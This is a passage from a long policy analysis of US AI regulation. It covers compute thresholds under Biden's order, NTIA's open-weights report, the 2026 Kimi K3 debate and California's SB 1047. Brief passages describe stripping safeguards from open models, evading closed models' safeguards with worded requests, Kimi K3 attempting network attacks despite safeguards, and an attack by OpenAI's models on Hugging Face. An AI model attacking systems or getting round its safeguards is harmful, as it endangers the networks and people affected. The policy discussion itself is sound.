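BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would spend about 330 hours, or two months of one employee's time. That expense is tiny for a company that can pay for a training run of this size, so the argument that compliance costs protect incumbents has little force here. Compliance would not have delayed a rival either, because it did not have to wait for a response before training or releasing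 its model.

Critics objected more to the use of the Defense Production Act, a dispute reviewed in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024). Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued that the Act was for emergencies and should not support peacetime rules unrelated to defence production. Past surveys had mostly been one-off industry studies, while the new reports would continue indefinitely. BIS could also ask about subjects the rule did not list. Bullock considered these reasonable policy objections but weak legal ones, because the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties had used it for other purposes, such as supplying natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis.

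The companies most likely to sue had little interest in doing so. Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of four times, and to allow more time to answer. OpenAI asked it to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. Neither opposed mandatory reporting in principle, and both already shared similar information voluntarily. In October 2024 Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. It did, and BIS never issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never began.

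### How to estimate training compute

A developer can calculate its training compute from its own records. Outsiders can estimate it if they know the size of the model and the amount of training data, which developers count in tokens (words or fragments of words). For a standard language model, the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies a value by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, only the parameters in use count.

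Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the size of AI models, gives the same figure. That is 38% of the order's threshold, so Meta would not have had to report the model. The same model would have reached the threshold if trained on about 41 trillion tokens (10^26 ÷ (6 × 405 billion)), 2.6 times as many as Meta used. With 15.6 trillion tokens, the number Meta used, a model would have needed about 1.07 trillion parameters to reach the threshold.

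The law has to specify which training counts toward the threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly and measuring it again each time would be a burden. They also found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining and, in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model, about 14%. Counting fine-tuning would make no difference to Llama. But a developer that used 9.5 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and another 14% in fine-tuning would have had to report under BIS's proposed rule but not under Heim and Koessler's method.

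### Compute as a first filter

The order used training compute as a proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defended this use because a developer can estimate compute in advance and because compute tracks cost, two reasons that Anderljung and colleagues also gave. They added that a cloud company can verify the estimate without seeing the developer's code or data, and that cutting compute to avoid the rule will normally produce a weaker model. They estimated that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $70 million at 10^26 operations and $7 million at 10^25, excluding staff and experiments.

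Training a model with more compute reduces its errors in predicting its training data, and fewer errors tend to mean better abilities. Better abilities give people more ways to misuse the model and more reasons to rely on it. Each of these relationships is loose. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, at least for a time, and the harm from a model also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore called compute a very crude proxy for risk. They wanted regulators to use it only to choose which models to examine more closely, and then to use tests of ability to decide which safeguards to require. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant's concentration has passed a set level before they study the risk in detail.

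Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in 2024. She questioned whether training compute predicts risk and warned that any threshold could soon become obsolete, as newer small models often outperform older large ones. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the limited role of thresholds in existing rules, but they conceded much of her evidence. Improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the low end of that range, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would become roughly as capable as one pretrained with 1.9 × 10^26 operations, though the model itself would remain below the threshold.

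Both sides therefore accept that compute is a poor measure of danger but disagree about which duties it can justify. Wrongly flagging a safe model burdens its developer much less under the order's reporting duty than it would under a licensing requirement. But lighter duties do not answer Hooker's objection about dangerous models below the threshold, because the order did not require developers to report them.

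The biological threshold is harder to defend. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether it made sense, because researchers had little evidence on how compute affects the abilities of specialised biological tools, and data quality matters much more for them. These tools also need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models need, so a low threshold could cover many more laboratories than a regulator could supervise.

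A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing power gets cheaper. In 2023 it was about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, so it applied mainly to future models. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys in machine learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost less than $9 million by the end of 2030. Start-ups that the order exempted at first would then have to report, as critics of thresholds feared. Biden's order directed Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, so Commerce could have raised the threshold to spare those firms, or lowered it as better algorithms made smaller training runs more dangerous.

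### Reasoning models, distillation and compute spent at use

Heim and Koessler wrote in mid-2024, shortly before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in a long intermediate text before answering. This training can require much more computing after pretraining than older chatbots needed. If a developer uses as much computing in that later stage as in pretraining, Heim and Koessler's method would leave out half of the training total. BIS's broader definition of training would have included that half.

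Neither definition counts the compute used to run a model after training. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, since the computer does not adjust the weights. A 405-billion-parameter model therefore uses about 8 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens, and a hundred times as many to write 100,000. The extra tokens may let the model solve a problem it otherwise could not, but its training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for compute used in running models, found that every existing threshold regime it examined relied on training compute and none attached a duty to compute used after training. The order's reporting requirement for computing clusters came closest, since a cluster that can train a large model can also run many copies of one.

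Distillation creates another gap. If a developer trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then used its outputs to train a smaller model with 5 × 10^24, it would have to report only the first, even if the second had most of the same abilities. If another company did the distilling, that company would have nothing to report. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, which sets its main threshold at 10^25, suggests counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data, though this is difficult when the data comes from someone else's model. *Beyond Training* also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to build a frontier model below a threshold, such as enlarging an existing model or reusing parts of one.

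The Chinese company DeepSeek made this concern more urgent in January 2025 when it released its reasoning model R1. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that R1 supposedly cost only $6 million, although its full development cost seems to have been much higher. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $6 million buys less than a tenth of the compute needed to reach the order's threshold.

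Nobody has reliably measured how much these methods have weakened the relationship between training compute and ability. Epoch AI declined to estimate o1's training compute from its test scores because the extra compute spent on each answer distorts the comparison. The threshold remains useful for finding the companies that invest the most, which are often the first to reach a new level of ability, but it is much less useful for finding companies that copy that ability cheaply a few months later. A rule that relies on the threshold alone lets those followers compete freely but leaves their models unexamined, so it cannot satisfy people who want oversight of every dangerous model. *Beyond Training* keeps the threshold as a first screen and proposes separate governance for what happens after training.

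### How many models are above 10^26

When BIS proposed its rule in September 2024, it believed that all or virtually all models in use fell below the threshold. The first known model to cross it was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). CSIS, citing Epoch AI's data, counted three models above the threshold by May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26.

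These counts rest on estimates, because most leading developers no longer publish the size of their models or training data. Epoch AI's figures from mid-2025 differ from the later count:

| Model | Estimated training compute | Share of the 10^26 threshold | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | High precision |
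| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150% | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% | High precision |

This table puts GPT-4.5 below the threshold and Claude Opus 4 above it, while CSIS's count puts GPT-4.5 above it and omits Claude Opus 4. For some models without published details, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put either GPT-4.5 or Claude Opus 4 on the other side of the threshold.

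The count of three is almost certainly too low. It does not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws led the White House in spring 2026 to consider reviewing models before release. Epoch AI had projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used a different method and forecast 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. The public count may be below these forecasts because training grew more slowly than expected, developers disclosed less, or both.

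Mandatory reports would have let the government identify the models above the 10^26-operation threshold, but the public still couldn't have done so, because BIS would have kept the reports confidential. Without them, outsiders must guess which models such a threshold covers, and a regulator must depend on developers to identify themselves. Epoch AI projected 200 models above the threshold by the start of 2030. Overseeing that many would take far more staff than overseeing three, even if only a few companies had trained them, which weakens the argument that a small inspectorate could watch a handful of projects.

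### Competition in the same order

Section 5.3 of Biden's order also directed agencies developing AI policies to use their existing powers to promote competition. They were to address concentrated control of key inputs, stop unlawful collusion and prevent dominant firms from disadvantaging their rivals. Elsewhere, the Federal Register text lists those inputs as semiconductors, computing power, cloud storage and data.

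The section encouraged the Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency that enforces antitrust law, to consider using its powers, including writing rules. It told Commerce to give start-ups access to the semiconductor research programmes that Congress had funded in 2022, including equipment, data sets and designs. The Small Business Administration was to put up to $2 million in prize money towards accelerators that supported AI businesses, and to check whether its loan programmes covered the cost of adopting AI. Another section launched a pilot to give researchers access to public computing.

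The order combined oversight of a few large developers with help for their smaller competitors, and did not treat these aims as incompatible. The oversight provisions were stronger because they legally required large developers to file reports, whereas the competition provisions mostly asked agencies to use their existing powers and budgets. A $2 million prize fund, divided among accelerators, could help small firms build applications, but it was too small to help anyone enter a market where the chips for one training run cost about $70 million. Creating new frontier developers would have required far more money from Congress or a successful antitrust case.

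### Repeal and survival in state law

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation removed the instruction behind BIS's proposed rule and the duty to keep the threshold up to date. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had also used a compute threshold in a rule on chip exports to decide which model weights needed export controls, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains.

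The computing threshold outlasted the order, and CSIS found that it remained the reference point for most state bills on frontier models. California and New York both used the 10^26 threshold, together with a test of company revenue, in laws their governors signed in 2025. Both states required developers to publish their safety practices, which Biden's order had only asked them to report confidentially to the federal government.

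## The federal decision not to restrict open model weights

Biden's order required reports from the largest developers, but it left the question of open weights to a study by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. NTIA collected 332 public comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The agency advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor them and keep the option of acting later.

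### Why open weights are the hardest case

Regulators can supervise a closed model through its developer, but they lose that control once the weights are public. Hosting sites can delete the files, but people who have already downloaded them can still share copies. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

Removing a published model's safeguards takes far less skill and computing than building a model. People also get around the safeguards of closed models, usually with cleverly worded requests, but the developer can screen what they send and adjust its defences. NTIA found that such measures do not work reliably once users have the weights.

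An open developer can test a model before release or publish a safety plan, but it cannot promise to prevent misuse afterwards, trace modified versions or shut down every copy. A law that requires any of the last three therefore amounts to a ban on open weights, even if open weights do not appear in its text. Open developers raised this objection to the shutdown duty in California's SB 1047.

Such a law could also hurt companies that it exempts, because open weights are the main way for small firms to get a strong model they control. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, cited the start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor as examples on a podcast, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Both began with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and trained it further on their own data. A start-up that rents access to a closed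 model depends on a supplier that can cut off access and may also be a competitor. Hospitals and schools can run an open model without sending sensitive data to its developer.

Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings, which they cannot do through a chat window. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a big problem for research (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

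### The marginal-risk test

NTIA did not ask whether open models were dangerous in themselves. It asked how much danger or benefit they added to what already existed, and counted an effect as "marginal" only if it met three conditions:

1. The effect is larger with open weights than with closed ones.
2. It is larger for big general-purpose models than for smaller models or other technology, such as search engines.
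3. Future open models would add to the effect of those already published.

If a new open model can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, publishing its weights adds no risk when anyone can already get the same explanation from a closed chatbot, a public website or an older open model. The test keeps governments from treating open models more harshly than equally risky alternatives.

But if each model is compared only with its predecessors, a series of slightly more dangerous releases can add up to a serious threat without any single release looking worth stopping. NTIA did warn that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish another. It also recommended setting a threshold for each risk in advance, which would help if officials held the threshold steady as models improved.

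The evidence available in 2024 was limited. NTIA found that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. The added risk of cyberattacks was unclear, though NTIA thought fraudulent messages might be the biggest near-term problem. People were using open models to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, but most of these models were too small to meet the order's definition, so restrictions on large models would not have covered them. NTIA weighed these risks against the value of open models for cyber defence and safety research. It could not tell whether the risks outweighed the benefits, and it warned that proof of a serious danger might come only after someone had published the model that posed it.

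### The three options

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. Restriction could mean a ban on publication, export controls, or a staged release in which access widens as evidence accumulates. It might keep specialised biological models from people who would misuse them and stop rival countries from building on American work. But it would make models harder for outsiders to examine and could drive investment and talent abroad, and the danger would remain if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts had found for open-source software.

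Promotion could mean leaving developers alone or helping them through subsidies and government purchasing. This would burden companies least, but the government would learn little about emerging risks and might have to pay for the damage later.

NTIA chose monitoring but acknowledged that this approach also had drawbacks. Reporting duties could burden smaller companies most, and disclosures could expose trade secrets. A badly run programme might spend public money without reducing the risks much.

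### What NTIA found on competition

AI models are expensive to train but cheap to copy. NTIA compared them in this respect to books and television shows, and thought such markets tended to favour a few large companies. It expected open weights to help new firms enter the market for applications, such as customer service tools or legal analysis, because those firms would not have to build a model or pay to use one.

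NTIA did not expect open weights to change the frontier much, because a new frontier developer would still need chips, data and skilled staff. It warned that open models could create a false impression of competition, because many companies would sell AI products while a few controlled most of the computing and talent. A large company might also publish a model to make its own technology the standard and benefit from outsiders' unpaid improvements.

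These findings support part of the case that investors and open-source developers make for open weights. Restrictions would harm many small firms, but open weights do not create many frontier developers. Getting more companies to the frontier also requires a policy on chips and computing.

### Collect, evaluate and act

NTIA's *Recommendations* set out a three-step process. In the first step, the government would collect evidence by funding research, encouraging audits and, where the law allowed, requiring audits of some closed models. The most advanced closed models would serve as an early warning, since open models were likely to gain similar abilities later. The government would also decide which models needed testing before their developers published the weights. For each risk, officials would choose something to measure, a threshold and a set of possible responses.

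Next, NTIA wanted officials to evaluate the evidence and track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. If the runway is six months and a closed model becomes able to break into computer networks in January, officials have until about July to decide what to do about open models. After that, restrictions are much less effective because an open model with the same ability is already available.

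Finally, the government would act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. It might control dangerous physical materials or improve email filters, without restricting the weights. It could also restrict the weights by requiring a licence before release or by letting developers offer a model only on their own servers. NTIA thought these restrictions needed significant evidence and would depend heavily on international agreement.

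The government lacked the capacity to monitor open models, as NTIA admitted. It needed technical specialists with access to the models, social scientists to study the effects, and lawyers to determine what was permissible. Without them, monitoring would have differed little from leaving open models alone.

The NTIA report is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Biden administration wanted to limit AI development to a few closed developers. NTIA opposed immediate restrictions, suggested subsidies for open models, and wanted audits of the closed laboratories that such a plan would have favoured. However, the report was only advice from one agency and cannot show what other officials wanted in private. It also kept licensing available as a later option. The administration's published policy was to supervise the largest developers while leaving open models on the market, and the Trump administration's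 2025 Action Plan supported open models even more strongly.

### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the model had 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek's R1 had caused similar alarm eighteen months earlier.

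American officials suspected that Chinese developers had distilled American models. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his agency considered Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft, and Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the administration was considering sanctions. Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin replied that the improvement came mainly from original design work, according to Lü Qian's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (2026).

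On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published the letter defending open weights. Nvidia's copy lists the original signatories, who included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Mistral, but not the three leading closed laboratories, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after news coverage had focused on their absence (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

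The signatories wanted more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared data and testing tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They also asked policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation, a common way to improve models, from unlawful copying of closed ones.

Many of them had money at stake. Lü pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and that it planned to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back start-ups that mostly cannot afford to train a large model from scratch. But those start-ups do depend on open-weight models. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 of them, said that a ban would threaten the existence of hundreds of companies (quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026)).

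### Anthropic's position and its critics

Sacks accused Anthropic of not wanting competition. He argued that if officials labelled Chinese open models as stolen property, American developers would stop building on them, which would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open source.

Amodei answered in a statement from Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models. He agreed that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition. But he argued that it would do nothing for security, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He added that the most dangerous Chinese model might be one trained in secret for the army, which rules on published weights would not affect.

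That addresses the accusation that Anthropic wanted a ban, but not all of Sacks's complaint. Anthropic does want action against industrial-scale distillation. If the government accuses a Chinese laboratory of theft, a cautious start-up may avoid that laboratory's models even if using them remains legal. Similarly, Axios reported that advocates of open models feared that treating distillation as theft could restrict models whose developers had not copied anyone.

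Other critics focused on Amodei's proposal for mandatory safety tests. Masnick argued that Anthropic claimed to oppose a ban on open models while seeking to forbid everything that makes them good, and noted that the company had never released an open model. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, found Amodei's statement ambiguous. Amodei had praised open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

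How much the tests would restrict open models depends on whether examiners remove a model's refusals before testing. If they test the model as released, an open model may pass because it refuses harmful requests, even though users can later remove those refusals. If they remove the refusals first, a sufficiently capable open model will fail, while an equally capable closed model may pass because its developer controls access. Mandatory testing could then act as a ban on open models above some level of capability. That might be the right result for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Amodei wanted to use the tests to decide whether to restrict open models, and cited research on training methods that might make them safer.

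Alexander preferred to wait. He estimated that closed models were about six months ahead of the best open ones, which would give society some warning. He also expected small attacks to come before catastrophic ones and to prompt the government to act. He acknowledged the main weakness in this argument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

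The government did not impose a ban. In early August the White House exempted American open-weight models from its new voluntary testing framework, Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. By mid-October the government had not added Chinese open-model companies to the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist, over distillation. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) described a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American alternatives.

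### A trade between closed and open developers

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer suggested one such form of support in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* in October 2026. The leading laboratories were asking Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they could cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Under the proposal, a laboratory that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

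Gupta, Fuller and Speer argued that American open releases were too irregular for developers to plan around, while Chinese models won users mainly on price. Any company with servers can host an open model, and competition among hosts pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. Regular American releases would give small firms the same low prices without making them depend on companies subject to Chinese law.

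The proposal would let a few frontier developers work together while supplying everyone else with open models. But it would bind only laboratories that wanted the antitrust protection, and Congress would have to stop them from using that protection to coordinate prices or release dates. Also, if Chinese open models are about six months behind the American frontier, an American model released a year late would already be out of date.

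### Whether the 2024 evidence still holds

NTIA's finding on weapons is too old to rely on. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Open models have since advanced well beyond those of 2024. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) rated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released seven months after Claude Opus 4. GLM-5.2 also blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. These results don't measure how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a weapon, but they make it unsafe to assume that it would help no more than the internet does.

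The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. TechInformed reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such operations. Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American models, which achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks while it achieved none, according to The Decoder. Open models also helped defenders that month, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used them to fend off an attack by OpenAI's models.

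CAISI's work also measures something NTIA wanted to know, which is how long policymakers have to act before open models catch up with the most advanced closed ones. In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of a closed model released six months earlier, and the cyber ability of one released four months earlier. Congress has never passed an AI safety law that quickly, so any power to restrict a dangerous open model would have to exist before the danger appeared.

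The competition finding has held up better. Open models now put more pressure on the leaders' prices than NTIA expected, but most firms that download them still cannot afford to train a frontier model. Regulators also keep some control because Kimi K3 is so large. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory, so many users will need a commercial host that the law can reach. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

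NTIA's advice against restriction remains sound for models no more capable than those already available, because banning another such model would remove little risk and hurt the firms that depend on open models. The evidence no longer supports leaving more capable models untested. NTIA itself wanted the government to identify models that needed testing before their weights became public, and the White House exemption of August 2026 left out American open models altogether.

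## California's SB 1047 and its veto

While NTIA was studying open weights, California's legislature was drafting safety requirements for the developers of the largest models, both open and closed. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Both chambers passed it at the end of August by about three votes to one, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. SB 1047 was the first American bill on the safety of frontier models to reach a governor.

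### The February text

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was much broader than the bill Newsom received. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any model likely to perform about as well on standard tests. Because it set no minimum cost, it could eventually have covered a small company with a cheap training run as algorithms improved.

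Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. A developer that made the determination certified it under penalty of perjury and avoided most other duties. A small firm could qualify if its model would score below one that had already qualified. Other developers had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, write a safety plan and follow guidance from a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

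In April, legislators replaced the determination with a similar "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, because a developer had to judge the model before it existed and so could never train it. The Chamber was right that nobody can test an untrained model, but a developer that did not claim the exemption could still train the model under the safeguards.

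The February text also included a competition rule that would have required companies selling access to covered models or large computing clusters to publish uniform prices. A cloud company could not have quietly given a favoured AI developer a better rate than a start-up buying the same amount.

### What the amendments removed and added

By early June the bill had a cost test as well as a computing test. That month's analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), proposed removing the bill's exemption and requiring every covered developer to assess its risks. It also proposed limiting the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled, because open-source developers had objected that nobody can switch off a downloaded copy.

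The committee insisted that the bill did not create a licensing regime, but one of its amendments came close to creating one. It would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The final version instead required yearly audits and let developers release models without waiting for one.

In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee made further concessions to the bill's critics. By the time the bill passed, it no longer contained:

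- the Frontier Model Division, although a nine-member board would still approve regulations written by an existing state agency;
- criminal liability for perjury;
- the demand that a safety plan give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks, which became a duty to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law;
- fines on developers for safety violations that had caused no harm and posed no imminent threat;
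- the duty to publish uniform prices.

In return, the attorney general gained broader power to seek injunctions. Under the February text, a court could issue a preventive order only after harm or an imminent threat. The final text dropped this limit. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gave the example of a court ordering a developer to fix a serious vulnerability before any critical harm occurred.

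### The duties in the final text

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Newsom, aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person. It included other harms of comparable severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion resembles NTIA's marginal-risk test.

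A developer's duties followed the life of the model:

1. Before training, it would protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety plan, redacting trade secrets and dangerous details. The plan had to explain how the developer would test the model, including for the effects of later modifications, and when it would shut the model down.
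2. Before release, or any use beyond training and testing, it would assess whether the model could cause critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It would also take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make any harm traceable to the model.
3. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model or put it to use.
4. From 2026 it would hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report. It would also send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

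Employees who reported dangers to the state would have legal protection, even if the model was too small for the other duties to apply.

Under SB 1047, a developer would have decided for itself whether its model was safe enough, without asking permission, and the attorney general could have challenged that decision in court. To judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Courts would therefore have compared a newcomer's plan with those written by OpenAI and Google, which would have given the leading companies some influence over the legal standard.

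If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or $10 million for a $100 million run. For a later violation, it could reach 30%. The attorney general could also seek damages.

The bill would also have placed duties on anyone operating a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, the same speed at which Biden's order asked owners to report their clusters. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for. The operator would also have had to keep these records for seven years and be able to cut the customer off.

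### The double test and the falling price of computing

Until 2027, SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer would have estimated this cost using cloud prices, even if it owned its chips, and excluded salaries and failed experiments. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the number of operations each year, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure, apart from adjustments for inflation.

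Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run at the threshold would then take:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour the run costs $139 million, so a model just above 10^26 operations is covered. At $1 it costs $69 million, and the same model is exempt. The two tests meet at $1.44 per chip-hour. Below that price, a developer must use more than 10^26 operations to spend $100 million:

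| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest run covered by the double test |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 operations |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 operations |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 operations |

A test based on operations alone would cover every run in the middle column, so as prices fell it would apply to companies with smaller and smaller budgets. The double test never covers a company that spends less than $100 million on a run, but as prices fall it exempts larger and larger models. Faster chips at the same hourly price have the same effect. The double test therefore protects small firms but sacrifices some safety, because a model is no less dangerous for having been trained on cheaper chips. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection foresaw this and noted that the legislature might have to lower the dollar figure.

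Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, told the committee that models trained with more than 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated that year that renting the chips would cost about $70 million. At that price, a model just over the computing threshold would have been exempt from the start.

The bill set a separate test for fine-tuned models. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on computing. At the prices in the example, that many operations cost $42 million or $21 million, so the operations threshold would have decided most cases. A company that spent $15 million at $2 per chip-hour would have used only about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable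 care over the modified model.

The bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition left a gap, because a copy fine-tuned for less was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the original. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supported the bill, described a derivative more loosely as any copy or modified version, and added that people who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties.

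That gap matters because changing a model's behaviour takes little data. The committee cited OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning starts to have an effect after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, whereas GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion, according to leaked figures. The bill would have required the original developer's tests to account for later modifications, but a court would have had to decide how far the developer's responsibility extended.

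### Supporters and opponents

In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a release from his office, Wiener said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". Most of those companies objected to it. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns, and OpenAI argued that regulation belonged to the federal government and that the bill created legal uncertainty. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for a federal licensing agency, which would have had far more power over OpenAI than the bill would have given California.

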